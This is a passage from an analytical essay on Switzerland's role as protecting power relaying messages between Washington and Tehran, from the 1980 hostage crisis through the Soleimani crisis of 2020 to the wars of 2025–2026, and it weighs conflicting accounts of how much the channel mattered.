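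No public account explains who translates the messages, or whether the ambassador delivers the original English. In 1980 Lang could speak French with Iran's president, Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, who had studied in Paris. Leitner speaks some Farsi, according to Swissinfo's *Who is Trump's Swiss postman in Tehran?*, but probably would not want to rely on it to deliver a threat of war. Iten took an interpreter when he visited an American prisoner in 1981. If an ambassador did the same at the foreign ministry, one more person would know the contents of the message.

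The Swiss deliver messages to Iran's foreign ministry and cannot follow them once the foreign minister has them. The American officials who spoke to Hinshaw and colleagues described the channel as a link to Iran's top leadership, but Iran's armed forces answer to the supreme leader, and no outsider has described how a message gets from the ministry to him. So when the Swiss confirm delivery, Washington learns that the foreign ministry has the message, but not whether the commanders have seen it.

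The reply seems to go back the same way. The foreign minister calls the ambassador, who receives the answer and sends it over the Swiss network. Iran could use Pakistan's embassy in Washington instead, but in January 2020 Zarif replied through Leitner, probably because it was easier. The Swiss ambassador was in the same city, and the Swiss line to Washington was already in use.

Swiss ambassadors also supply Washington with their own knowledge of Iran. Welti went to Washington twice a year for consultations. Leitner regularly attended closed sessions with officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, who wanted to hear about Iran's opaque politics. This goes well beyond delivering messages, and an Iranian official might reasonably be careful about what he tells a Swiss ambassador.

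### When Iran summons the Swiss ambassador

A government that wants to protest formally usually summons the offending state's ambassador. Iran has no American ambassador, so it summons the Swiss ambassador instead. The Basler Zeitung reports that it has done so repeatedly over the past forty years when relations with Washington were especially bad. In June 2025 it summoned Ambassador Nadine Olivieri Lozano within hours of the first missiles hitting Tehran, although Israel had fired them.

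The first serious case came at the start of the mandate, on 24 April 1980, when the United States tried to free the hostages by force. A sandstorm disabled three helicopters, another helicopter collided with a transport plane in the desert, and eight American soldiers died. Bani-Sadr ordered Lang to his office. Lang later told Widmer that he had sworn to Bani-Sadr that nobody in Switzerland had known of the operation, and that Bani-Sadr had believed him. The Swiss then had to return the bodies, which they handed over to the United States at Zurich airport on 6 May.

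Only about a week earlier, the State Department had sent its text about "equality and mutual respect" through Lang's embassy while the American military was preparing the raid. The Swiss can deliver a message accurately without knowing whether it matches what the sender is about to do. If Bani-Sadr had not believed Lang, he could have concluded that the Swiss had helped deceive him.

A summons can be public while only the two governments and the Swiss know what was said at the meeting. On 5 January 2020 Iran summoned the Swiss envoy to protest against President Trump's threats on Twitter to strike Iranian sites. The Swiss foreign ministry confirmed that a meeting had taken place under the mandate but called its contents "confidential", according to Swissinfo's *How 'messenger' Switzerland deals with the US and Iran*.

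Summoning the Swiss ambassador lets Iran show its own public that it is standing up to Washington and send a calmer message in the same conversation. Zarif may have done both at once, since he gave the ambassador a more restrained message for Washington on the day of that summons, though no account establishes whether it was the same meeting.

### The consular work

Messages take up only part of the embassy's time. Welti estimated that the whole American mandate made up about a third of his work. Leitner said in 2019 that it made up as much as half of his, and that the workload had grown since the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. Most of the staff who work on the mandate deal with passports, pensions and prisoners.

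When Iten took over the section in 1981, it had 25 employees, four of them Swiss. The Iranian staff had all worked at the American embassy. The section's building in the north of Tehran, half an hour by car from the Swiss embassy, was full of people who wanted documents certified or hoped to travel to the United States. By Welti's time the section had shrunk to eleven people. It cannot issue visas, deal with immigration or print American emergency passports, so even a traveller with a dying relative may wait several weeks for a passport.

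Prison visits are harder. Iten describes the case of Nassry Kahn, an Afghan-born American whom Iran arrested in March 1980 and accused of spying. Iran at first treated him as a citizen of Iran and Afghanistan, which delayed any Swiss visit. The section used American documents to get his US citizenship recognised and first saw him in Tehran's Evin prison in March 1981. Prison officials sat in on every visit, whereas the Red Cross insists on seeing prisoners without witnesses.

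The prosecutor, Asadollah Lajevardi, told Iten he would hold the Swiss responsible if the United States ever sent Kahn back to Iran. Iten replied that a protecting power was like a lawyer, whom nobody blames when a client reoffends, and Lajevardi dropped the point. On a later visit, Iten persuaded Kahn to behave more calmly and, with the prosecutor's permission, gave him two letters from his wife.

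An arrest can easily become a matter for the two governments. Welti explained that it may attract public attention in the United States and put the American government under pressure. Washington then gets involved, and the ambassador takes over from the consular staff.

The office lost much of its routine work on 15 October 2025. The FDFA's *Embassy of Switzerland* (2025) notice said the change reinforced American advice not to travel to Iran. It set out what would stop and what would continue:

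- The section stopped accepting applications for full-validity passports and for certificates of American citizenship for children born in Iran. It also stopped charging fees to notarise documents, because it no longer offered the service.
- It continued to take emergency passport applications, register deaths, arrange emergency money, help detained Americans and check on people's welfare when security allowed.
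- For the time being, it also continued to distribute pensions and Social Security payments and to serve American court papers on the Iranian government.

The cuts probably did little harm to the message channel. The ambassador carries the political messages, and the services that ended mainly involved American citizens and their paperwork. Swiss officials kept the work that brings them into contact with the Iranian authorities, such as helping detainees and delivering court papers. They also kept helping families send home the dead. The FDFA's *Shipment of Remains* (2026) tells families to have the body taken to Iran's State Forensic Organization and to have an American funeral home confirm in writing to the Swiss office that it is ready to receive the body.

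### Algeria, Oman, Qatar and direct talks

Both governments have used the Swiss mainly for short official messages and cases involving individual citizens, and have often chosen another state when they had terms to negotiate. This began with the hostage crisis. In February and March 1980 Switzerland secretly hosted American diplomats, under false names, in a Bern hotel for talks with two lawyers acting for Iranian moderates. They agreed on a plan, but Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's revolutionary leader, wrecked it by leaving the hostages' fate to parliament. Parliament later chose Algeria as mediator, and the hostages went free on 20 January 1981. The Swiss still had a small part in the release. The Americans feared that Iran would keep some hostages back, so the plane did not leave until Lang had boarded and collected all 52 hostages' signatures.

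Oman played a similar role before the 2015 nuclear agreement. American and Iranian officials met there secretly in 2013, with the sultan's help, and worked on the outline of a deal. The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike* credits the Swiss channel with helping to start the Obama administration's negotiations. The Swiss channel may have carried useful messages, but meeting face to face in Oman was a much better way to negotiate because officials could make a proposal and hear objections the same afternoon. Through an embassy, each question and answer has to be delivered separately.

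The two sides have also talked directly when their leaders were able to. Iran's foreign minister, Kamal Kharrazi, said that contacts had increased, in public and behind the scenes, while Iran helped to set up a new Afghan government after the Taliban fell. He was "shocked" when President George W. Bush then placed Iran in an "axis of evil" in January 2002, according to Dawn's *US missed chances to win over Iran* (2002). After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the Swiss were again carrying messages between the two sides to help them avoid a clash.

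The United Nations in New York makes direct contact easier, because Iran keeps a mission there and its ministers come every autumn. John Kerry, then secretary of state, met Zarif there in September 2013, and Presidents Obama and Rouhani spoke by telephone the next day. Neither side needed a neutral embassy to arrange the meeting, since both already used the building. But a meeting between ministers is hard to hide, and in both countries opponents of an agreement can attack a politician for attending. A Swiss ambassador's visit to the foreign ministry in Tehran attracts much less attention.

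Washington and Tehran do not always want to use the same route. When Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran, he gave the Swiss a telephone number to pass to the Iranians and said he would like them to call. Hinshaw and colleagues report that the Iranians kept using the Swiss. Iran probably thought that a call would look like giving in to the sanctions, while a message through Switzerland would not.

Prisoner exchanges are the main exception to the rule that the Swiss only deliver messages. In December 2019 Zarif and the American envoy Brian Hook sat in separate rooms at Zurich airport while Swiss officials directed an exchange. After another exchange in June 2020, the FDFA's *Switzerland's good offices* described negotiating with both states as one of Switzerland's functions under the mandate, and said that work to build trust for the deal had gone on for years. In the September 2023 exchange,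 Qatar mediated between the two governments and the Swiss handed five Americans over to US officials in Doha, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland supports prisoner exchange between the USA and Iran* (2023).

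## The messages of January 2020

In the first week of January 2020 the United States killed Iran's most powerful general, and Iran answered with ballistic missiles. That week the two governments exchanged messages through the Swiss embassy in Tehran. Hinshaw and colleagues reported in the Wall Street Journal of 11 January that the exchange had helped to defuse the crisis. Five days later, in the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger, Widmer drew on their article and went further, writing that Switzerland had played a major part in preventing a war. Neither government has published the messages, so the claim depends on officials' accounts of them.

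| Date | In public | Through the Swiss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | An American drone strike kills Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad | An American note in the morning, and Iran's written reply in the evening |
| 4 January | President Trump threatens to hit 52 Iranian targets | No reported message |
| 5 January | Foreign Minister Zarif answers Trump on Twitter | An Iranian protest, and a calmer message for Washington |
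| 8 January | Iran fires missiles at two bases in Iraq; Trump says Iran "appears to be standing down" | An Iranian message that the retaliation is over |

### The killing of Soleimani and the American note

The crisis began on 27 December 2019, when rockets hit a base near Kirkuk in Iraq and killed an American contractor. The United States blamed Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia that Iran supports, and bombed five of its sites two days later, killing at least 25 of its members. On 31 December protesters, many of them from the same militia, broke into the grounds of the American embassy in Baghdad.

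Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, the part of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad, and American officials held him responsible for the deaths of about 600 American troops in Iraq. At 12:47 a.m. on 3 January, American drones destroyed his car and its escort car as he left Baghdad airport. These details come from *How Trump Pushed U.S. and Iran to the Brink of War* (Baker, Bergman and colleagues, 2020), a New York Times reconstruction that drew on interviews with dozens of officials, diplomats and others in the United States, Europe and the Middle East.

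Washington's note reached the Swiss embassy within hours, and the Swiss took it to the Iranian foreign ministry that morning. Accounts differ on who delivered it. Hinshaw and colleagues, citing American and Swiss officials, write that the ambassador, Markus Leitner, handed it to Zarif in person. The Swiss foreign ministry said it was delivered by its chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy when the ambassador is away. Baker and colleagues also write that Leitner went to the ministry, but their source is a Swiss analyst who may have been repeating what others had told him. Which diplomat went made no difference to the crisis, but if the Swiss ministry is right, the best-known account is wrong about a simple fact that its sources should have known.

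Zarif was angry. According to a US official, he called Pompeo, the American secretary of state, "a bully" and the United States "the cause of all the problems". American officials presumably learned of these remarks from the Swiss.

That evening Iran called the Swiss envoy back to collect what a ministry spokesman described as the "proper" answer, The Jerusalem Post reported. Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, then revealed the exchange on television the same day, describing the "foolish message" he had received and the "decisive response in writing" he had given.

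### What did the note ask for?

Hinshaw and colleagues summarise the American note as "Don't escalate". But Rear Admiral Ali Fadavi, the deputy commander of the Revolutionary Guards, said on Iranian state television the same night that the Americans had told Iran to "get revenge in proportion to what we did" if it wanted revenge, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says US has asked for ‘proportionate response’ to Soleimani’s killing*. American officials disputed this, and analysts doubted that the note had been so explicit.

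Asking Iran to respond proportionately, rather than just not to escalate, accepts that it will strike and suggests how hard it may do so. That is much more useful to a government that has already promised revenge. Baker and colleagues describe a message between the two, in which the Americans warned against any retaliation that would provoke Trump into further military action. An Iranian officer could arrive at Fadavi's version by asking what kind of retaliation would not provoke Trump.

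Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Fadavi was speaking to a grieving public, and a plea for proportionate retaliation made the Americans look frightened. He used it to declare that they were in no position to determine Iran's response. American officials could hardly admit to telling Iran that they would tolerate some attack on their own troops.

In February, Zarif told NBC News that Pompeo's letter had been "extremely inappropriate" and had contained threats. According to Israel National News, he would not repeat the threats and said Pompeo should reveal what he had written. Zarif's description is compatible with either version, since a warning not to go too far normally comes with a threat about what will happen otherwise. But it is hard to reconcile with former Swiss ambassadors' statements that messages on this channel are always diplomatic and free of emotion.

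Fadavi's interview also indicates that a senior Guards commander knew of the note, or some version of it, by the evening of the day the Swiss delivered it. The message had therefore reached the Guards, who would choose and carry out the retaliation.

### Threats in public, a calmer message in private

On 4 January Trump wrote on Twitter that he had picked 52 Iranian targets, some of them important to Iranian culture, and would hit them "very fast and very hard" if Iran attacked Americans. The number stood for the hostages of 1979–81. Mark Esper, then the secretary of defense, later wrote in his memoir that the Pentagon had no such list, according to Iran Times' *Trump wanted to attack Iran in abstract but backed away* (2022). Esper said publicly at the time that hitting cultural sites would be a war crime.

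The threat was not empty, however, because Trump had agreed on further targets in case Iran's response called for more retaliation: an oil and gas facility, and a ship that the Guards used to direct small boats against tankers. Baker and colleagues report that the Iranians did not know this. Tehran could in principle have learned from a private message which threats to take seriously, but no account suggests that it did.

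Zarif replied on Twitter on 5 January that barbarians had ravaged Iran's cities before and that Iran was "still here". According to American officials, he also called in the Swiss ambassador that day and gave him a more restrained message for Washington.

The Iranian account of 5 January describes only a protest. According to Iran Watch's *Foreign Ministry Summons Swiss Envoy over Trump's Threats* (2020), Zarif's deputy, Abbas Araghchi, summoned the Swiss ambassador and gave him a strong note about the threats. If that was the only meeting, American officials may simply have found a formal protest restrained compared with Zarif's tweets. The claim that the channel cooled tempers relies heavily on the calmer message, but the evidence for that message comes from unnamed American officials.

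Like the Swiss, other governments urged restraint. A senior German diplomat sent his Iranian counterpart a text message asking for calm and got a terse but polite answer. President Emmanuel Macron of France spoke to Trump on 5 January and to Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, two days later. France and Japan both offered to mediate, which annoyed Trump, who dislikes middlemen. He evidently accepted the Swiss, who carried messages without adding proposals of their own.

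### The missile attack and its warnings

Iranian missiles began to land at 1:34 a.m. on 8 January (early evening on 7 January in Washington) at Ain al-Asad, an air base in western Iraq with about 2,000 American troops. According to CBS News' *Inside the attack that almost sent the U.S. to war with Iran*, Iran fired 16 missiles, and 11 hit the base. Each carried a warhead of more than 1,000 pounds, but the base's bunkers could withstand warheads of only about 60 pounds. The base had no defence against ballistic missiles.

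Iran did warn Iraq about the attack. According to Dawn's *Iraq says Iran informed it of imminent missile attack on US forces*, the office of the Iraqi prime minister, Adel Abdul Mahdi, said Iran had told it verbally that the response "had begun or would begin shortly". Iran said it would strike only places where American forces were, but did not name the places.

In a recording leaked in 2021, Zarif said that two Quds Force commanders had visited Abdul Mahdi about 45 minutes before the launch, and that the Americans had known of the strike before he did, Deccan Herald reported. In his 2024 memoir, he wrote that Araghchi had told him of the attack hours after it happened and that the last plan he had heard was to take time and wear the enemy down, according to Iran International's *Iran Alerted US Before Soleimani Revenge Strike, Zarif Affirms* (2024).

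The warning did not go through the Swiss because Iran's end of the Swiss channel is the foreign ministry, and the Guards had not told the foreign minister about the attack. Trump later said that the Iranians had informed him in advance. Ali Shamkhani, who was secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council during the crisis, denied after leaving the post that there had been any contact with the Americans before the attack. His denial could be literally true if the warning went only to the Iraqis and they passed it on.

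The Iraqi warning probably did not save the troops at Ain al-Asad either, if Zarif's figure of 45 minutes is right. *US, Iraqi soldiers at air base ‘had nearly eight hours advance warning’* (bne IntelliNews, 2020) reports that, according to two Iraqi officers who spoke to Reuters, soldiers there had started moving people and weapons to bunkers nearly eight hours before the missiles landed. Iran International says the Iraqis alerted the Americans hours ahead, in which case the warning would have done more to protect the troops.

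The Americans also had their own sources. A centre within the National Security Agency combined overhead images with intercepted communications and concluded that an attack was coming. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told CBS News that he had known Iran was buying commercial satellite pictures of the base. He delayed the evacuation until Iran had downloaded its last picture of the day, so that the Iranians would think the base was still full. More than 50 aircraft and about 1,000 troops then left.

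### "That was it"

After firing its missiles, Iran sent word through the Swiss that its retaliation was complete. Baker and colleagues paraphrase the message as "That was it". They report that the Swiss sent it by encrypted fax to their embassy in Washington. The embassy got it to Brian Hook, the State Department's envoy on Iran, two minutes after the Iranians handed it over, and Trump and Pompeo saw it within five minutes.

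These times leave the route unclear. A diplomat who collected a message at the foreign ministry could not have carried it back to the embassy's sealed room and sent it within two minutes. The Iranians may have telephoned the embassy or sent someone there, or the officials may have counted only from when the fax left Tehran. Either way, nobody in Bern can have considered the text for long before it went on to Washington.

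Esper confirms in his memoir that the State Department was exchanging messages with Iran through the Swiss embassy. He writes that Iran said the salvos were its last action, "even without determining the impact of their strike", and that it wanted things to end. Iran had therefore promised to stop before it knew whether the strike had killed anyone. In public, the Iranian government kept promising further revenge for years.

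Iran used at least three back channels that night, including the Swiss one, and the messages "were all the same", a person familiar with them told CNN (KVIA, *Iran sent 'multiple messages' to US that its attacks were done*). The United States answered that it was as concerned about the militias Iran supports as about Iran's own forces. The Swiss foreign ministry confirmed that "several messages" had passed through its channel during the crisis.

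Zarif also made the point in public. He tweeted that Iran "took & concluded" proportionate measures in self-defence and did not seek escalation or war. Trump tweeted "All is well!" minutes later, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site of the US Institute of Peace. (Zarif's "proportionate" might look like an echo of the American note, but proportionality is a standard condition of lawful self-defence, and he cited the UN Charter in the same sentence.)

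### From no casualties to 109

Trump addressed the country on the morning of 8 January. He said that Iran appeared to be standing down and that "no Americans were harmed", the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported. He announced more sanctions and did not mention the Swiss message.

The casualty report was wrong. Nobody died, but the blasts had injured soldiers' brains, and many of them noticed symptoms only hours later. The Pentagon's count rose as doctors examined them:

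- On 16 January the military reported 11 injured.
- On 24 January the Pentagon gave 34 cases of traumatic brain injury.
- On 28 January the figure was 50.
- On 11 February it was 109, of whom 76 had returned to duty.

Hinshaw and colleagues, writing on 11 January, still described an attack with no casualties. Iranian television was much further from the truth, claiming that 80 Americans had died. Twenty-nine soldiers received the Purple Heart, the American medal for the wounded. One of them, Major Alan Johnson, told CBS News a year after the attack that he had headaches every day.

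When Trump chose not to retaliate, he believed that the attack had hurt nobody. He at first called the injuries "not very serious", and the crisis had passed by the time the Pentagon gave its full count. An accurate count on the first night might have made it harder to hold back.

### Did the messages change what Iran did?

The Swiss channel can have helped to prevent a war only if war was a real possibility. Zarif told NBC that the two countries had been "very close to a war". Iran Times replied that many serious analysts thought the countries had never been close to war, because neither side wanted it. But two governments that do not want a war can still get into one if an attack kills more people than they expected. McKenzie estimated that without the evacuation the missiles could have killed 100 to 150 Americans and destroyed 20 or 30 aircraft, and he had a plan to retaliate if Americans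 died.

The messages must also have changed a decision, which on the Iranian side would be the choice of a limited strike in Iraq over something worse. The American note had reached the Guards by then, and a strike on two military bases was compatible with what the United States seems to have asked for.

Before anyone sent a note, however, American officials already expected a limited response. Gina Haspel, the director of the CIA, told colleagues before the killing that Iran would most likely fire missiles, to little effect, at Iraqi bases where Americans were stationed. McKenzie also expected a response short of an act of war. If Haspel could predict the attack from Iran's past conduct, Iran probably would have chosen it without Pompeo's letter.

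It is unclear whether Iran meant to spare lives. Zarif said the intention "was not to kill anybody", and some Trump administration officials came to believe that the missiles had deliberately missed the areas where Americans were. McKenzie thought Iran had expected to kill a number of American troops, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed it was trying to. McKenzie's reasons are quite strong. The missiles mostly hit what they were aimed at, and the last picture the Iranians had seen showed people at work and aircraft on the ground. But a government set on killing as many people as possible would not have warned Iraq. Iran may have wanted to destroy aircraft and accepted that some people would die.

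If McKenzie and Milley are right, the American note did not achieve its purpose. Iran attacked in a way that could have killed over a hundred people, and the evacuation prevented the deaths that would have led to American retaliation.

McKenzie credits deterrence. In an essay from his memoir, published by Middle East Transparent as *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran’s ruthless general*, he argues that killing Soleimani showed Iran an American resolve it had come to doubt. Iran then told its forces and allied militias to avoid major attacks on Americans. He does not mention the Swiss. He had reasons to prefer this explanation, since he was responsible for carrying out the strike and was writing in favour of a strong American military presence. Esper also noticed Iran trying much harder to restrain the Iraqi militias. That fits McKenzie's explanation, but it fits equally well with the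 possibility that Iran took the American message about the militias seriously.

### Did they change what Trump did?

There is a stronger case that Iran's message affected Trump's decision on the evening of the attack. American satellites could detect a launch, but they could not show whether Iran planned another. Commanders at Ain al-Asad kept their troops under cover after the barrage in case more missiles came. Iran's message supplied that information within minutes, while Trump's advisers were still discussing what to do. Baker and colleagues write that it persuaded him to stand down.

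Their own narrative includes other reasons, though. Esper told the president that there was no rush and that everyone should sleep on it. According to his advisers, by the time Trump went to bed he was relieved that nobody had died and eager for a way out. He had also held back before. In June 2019 he called off a strike on Iran at the last moment, after hearing that it might kill up to 150 people. He did not retaliate when the United States blamed Iran for an attack on Saudi oil facilities that September.

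The rocket attack of 27 December allows a rough comparison. American intelligence officials were monitoring communications between Kataib Hezbollah and the Guards and learned that the Iranians had not intended to escalate. The rockets had landed where American and Iraqi personnel were not normally present at that hour. (McKenzie, however, thinks the attackers wanted mass casualties.) Trump bombed the militia anyway, because an American had been killed. Reassuring evidence about Iran's intentions did not prevent retaliation in December, and it probably would not have prevented it in January if the missiles had killed a hundred soldiers.

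Trump would have received the message without the Swiss, because at least two other back channels carried it and Zarif tweeted much the same thing. According to Persian Heritage's *Did Tweets Help Deescalate Recent US-Iran Tensions?*, some experts thought the tweets had eased tensions and given private diplomacy time to work. The Swiss message may have arrived first, and a few minutes can matter when a president is choosing targets. But no account shows that Trump was about to order a strike when it came. The Swiss channel probably helped by making it easier for him to wait until morning, but it probably didn't prevent a war.

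### The officials who praised the Swiss

Much of the praise for the channel comes from people who had something to gain from praising it. A senior Trump administration official told Hinshaw and colleagues that the Swiss system was "like a light that never turns off". At the time, critics were accusing Trump of reckless escalation. A story about measured private messages suggested that his administration had been in control all along, despite his tweets.

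Iranian officials had an interest too. One told the Journal that "in the desert, even a drop of water matters". In an interview that Swissinfo's *Iran* reproduces, Mohammad Reza Haji Karim Jabbari, Iran's ambassador in Bern, said under his own name that the situation could be worse without Switzerland. The interview began with the payment channel for food and medicine that Switzerland was trying to set up for Iran. Jabbari had recently given the Swiss a list of the goods Iran lacked, so he had good reason to be polite to them. He did not describe any message that had changed his government's mind.

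Most of those who praised the Swiss made more modest claims about their role than the newspapers did. The American officials said the Swiss had helped to "avoid miscalculation", which is plausible but almost impossible to check. Welti wrote in 2026 that both countries "must have been" sending messages more measured than their public threats, but he was inferring this from his own time in the job.

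Esper is a better witness. He was at the White House that evening and had no obvious reason to flatter Switzerland. He published his account two years later, after leaving office, and was often critical of Trump. But in the passages that Iran Times quotes, he confirms only that Iran sent the message and what it contained, and does not attribute Trump's decision to it.

### The Ukrainian airliner

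A few hours after the missile attack, Iranian air defence crews shot down a Ukrainian passenger jet that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The crews had mistaken the jet for an American aircraft coming to retaliate.

The disaster may help to explain why Iran did so little in the following weeks. It led Iranians to protest against their own government and made further military action harder to justify. But it does not explain the events of that night well, because Iran sent its message on the evening of the attack, Washington time, and had probably decided to stop before the plane came down.

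The shooting also shows how one-sided the exchange was. Iran had told Washington that its retaliation was over, but no account reports that the United States promised that night not to strike back. Trump had not yet decided whether to do so, and the American reply that CNN describes was about the militias. He announced his decision the next morning, hours after the plane had crashed. An earlier American promise would still have had to pass from the foreign ministry to the Guards' missile crews, and the Guards had not even told the foreign minister that they were about to attack.

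## The Swiss channel in the wars of 2025 and 2026

In January 2020 a Swiss diplomat could take an American note to the Iranian foreign ministry within hours of the strike on Soleimani, because the strike had hit Baghdad and the Swiss embassy in Tehran was working normally. In the wars of 2025 and 2026, bombs fell on Tehran itself. Both times Switzerland closed its embassy and withdrew its staff from Iran, but said it was still acting as protecting power.

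### The embassy closes twice

Israel began bombing Iran in mid-June 2025. Over the following week, the Iranian foreign ministry repeatedly summoned the Swiss ambassador, Nadine Olivieri Lozano, to protest against Israel's attacks and President Trump's threats, according to The New Region's *Switzerland, Australia temporarily close Tehran embassies* (2025). Switzerland closed its embassy on 20 June because the fighting was so intense, so no Swiss envoy was in Tehran two days later when the United States joined the war by sending aircraft to bomb Iran's nuclear sites.

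Olivieri Lozano returned overland through Azerbaijan with a small team on 5 July, after Switzerland had consulted both governments, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss embassy in Tehran re-opens*. That week the Swiss intelligence service warned that Iranian espionage was a growing threat to Swiss diplomats, The Jerusalem Post reported.

The second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes. On 2 March the Swiss foreign ministry told Reuters that its channel had remained active, was available to both parties and "operates in both directions", but gave no details (Farge, 2026, *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*). "Active" could mean that messages were passing through the channel, or only that it was staffed and working.

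Four Swiss employees left Iran the next day. The last six, including the new ambassador, Olivier Bangerter, left by land on 11 March, and the embassy closed because the ministry could no longer guarantee their safety. The FDFA (2026) said it would keep a channel open between the two governments and pass on any messages they considered useful. It added that the mandate "can be exercised independently of geographical location".

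This is probably correct in law, since none of the three governments had withdrawn its consent and the Vienna Convention does not require the protecting power to keep an embassy open. It is less convincing as a description of the work, because with nobody in Tehran, the only consular service the ministry mentioned was information for Americans on the interests section's website.

The ministry's wording on the embassy's return to Tehran also suggests that location matters. In July 2025 it said that Switzerland was "once again in a position to fulfill its role" as protecting power, according to This is Beirut's *Switzerland Reopens its Embassy in Tehran*. This implies that Switzerland could not do so while its staff were away, although the ministry had said on 20 June that it was continuing to carry out the mandate. The ministry was more careful the second time, saying in FDFA's *Swiss embassy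 in Tehran to gradually reopen* (24 April 2026) that it could again fulfil the role "directly from Iran" and that the channel had stayed open in the meantime.

By then a ceasefire had held for about two weeks. At first only four Swiss employees returned, a technical team under a chargé d'affaires, and they could not yet offer consular services. The interests section reopened on 3 May. According to the Swiss Embassy in Tehran's *Foreign Interests Section* page, it could again provide most of the emergency services that remained after the cuts of October 2025 and would resume paying pensions, but it still could not accept applications for emergency passports. In August the embassy's services for its own visa applicants were also limited "for technical reasons", according to the Swiss Embassy in Tehran's *Embassy of Switzerland in Iran* (2026).

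### When no envoy can deliver by hand

Switzerland has not explained how it would have delivered a message between 11 March and late April. Its diplomats could have telephoned the Iranian foreign ministry, or handed a text to the Iranian ambassador in Bern or to one of Iran's missions to the United Nations. Any of these routes would have brought the message to the same ministry as before. But a telephone call would have been easier to intercept than the encrypted Swiss link, which ends in a sealed room in the Tehran embassy, and a text handed over in Bern would have depended on Iran's own communications during a bombing campaign.

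Messages may travel almost as fast as before. The larger loss is probably what an ambassador learns by delivering them in person. He sees who takes the message and how that person reacts, can answer questions on the spot, and may come away with a reply. Washington presumably learned of Zarif's anger in 2020 this way. Iran no longer has a representative of the United States to summon, and Washington loses the Swiss reports on Iranian politics just when they would be most useful.

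Other governments behaved as if delivering messages in person mattered. On 7 June 2026 Pakistan's interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, was in Tehran to deliver a message meant for the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, who had been in deep hiding since the start of the war, according to the Associated Press reconstruction *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal* (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026). Later that summer, on the tenth consecutive night of American strikes, Iran's interior minister flew to Islamabad with a message from President Masoud Pezeshkian and met Pakistan's army chief, Foreign Policy in Focus (2026) reported. The ministers may have travelled rather than telephoned because they feared interception or wanted to discuss the message as well as deliver it, and a leader in hiding presumably has good reason to stay off the telephone.

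In spring 2026, then, Switzerland could still pass on a text, but it could not do what these ministers did.

### Pakistan's secure relay

Oman and Qatar had handled earlier talks between the United States and Iran. Early in the war, Iran attacked both countries and others in the Gulf, many of which host American forces. Qatar said it would not mediate while under attack.

Pakistan had rarely mediated in a conflict of this size, but it borders Iran and was on good terms with both the Iranian and American governments. Ahmed and colleagues report that its negotiating team relayed messages between officials from the two countries over a secure system, and that staff could be sentenced to life in prison for leaking. They do not describe the system, so its security cannot be compared with that of the Swiss network.

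Pakistan's main advantage was its army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, who could speak directly to Trump and also had contacts in Tehran. A Swiss message normally goes to the State Department and then upwards. Charles Lyons-Jones, a former Australian diplomat who had worked in Pakistan, told the Associated Press that Munir's network became valuable once both sides wanted a deal. Access to Trump could not have produced a ceasefire while either government still preferred to fight.

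The United States and Iran agreed on 7–8 April to stop fighting for two weeks, DW's *How Pakistan brokered a US-Iran ceasefire, and what's next* (2026) reports. Days later, their representatives met in Islamabad for their first high-level talks in years. Trump then extended the truce indefinitely because Pakistan had asked for more time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Key Go-Between Switzerland to Reopen Embassy in Iran* (2026). He later said he had not really favoured the ceasefire and "did it as a favor to Pakistan". He may have said this to avoid admitting that he needed a truce, but Switzerland, on which he had imposed tariffs the year before, could not easily have given him the same excuse.

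Pakistan is also Iran's protecting power in Washington. This mandate does not appear in the Associated Press account, and the relay seems to have depended on Munir and the negotiating team. The mandate may still have helped, because Iranian officials had trusted Pakistan with their business for years.

There were doubts about Pakistan too. Welti, the former Swiss ambassador, argued in April that Pakistan was not enough to end the war. In May, *Pakistan faces pressure over mediator role in Iran war* (Janjua, 2026) described a government that had to balance its relations with Washington, Tehran, Beijing and its Gulf allies.

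### Who carried the warning of 3 May?

On Sunday 3 May the United States privately told Iran that the US Navy was about to start guiding ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and warned Iran not to interfere. Iran had almost completely closed the strait, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. According to Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation*, a high-level Trump administration official informed Iran, but the article doesn't name the official or any courier.

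Pakistan is a more likely courier than Switzerland, since Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was describing it as the mediator that week. The Swiss usually carry short official warnings of this kind, and their interests section reopened on the same day, but the date is probably a coincidence and they then had only a small team in Tehran. The official may also have sent the warning directly, because American and Iranian negotiators had met in Islamabad three weeks earlier and could have kept each other's telephone numbers.

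The warning did not stop Iran, whoever carried it. On Monday Iranian forces attacked American warships and commercial vessels, and targets in the United Arab Emirates. Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, suggested that the Revolutionary Guards sometimes went further than Iran's negotiators wanted. If so, the warning may have reached the negotiators without affecting the commanders. But Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, publicly praised the attacks for creating a "new equation". He did not appear to disagree with the Guards about them, which makes it less likely that the warning simply failed to get through.

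The private message also added little to what Trump announced on social media the same evening. It gave Tehran at most a few hours' notice and some assurance that the post was serious. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attacks stayed below the level that would restart major combat. The warning might have contributed to that restraint, but Iran had its own reasons not to restart the war.

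### Qatar's return and the memorandum of 17 June

In mid-May, after Iran had stopped striking Qatar, both sides asked Doha to help break the deadlock. Qatari officials began travelling quietly to Tehran and working alongside the Pakistanis. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Munir also went. Meanwhile, Egypt's intelligence chief, Hassan Rashad, opened a channel to General Ahmad Vahidi, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, who was in touch with the supreme leader.

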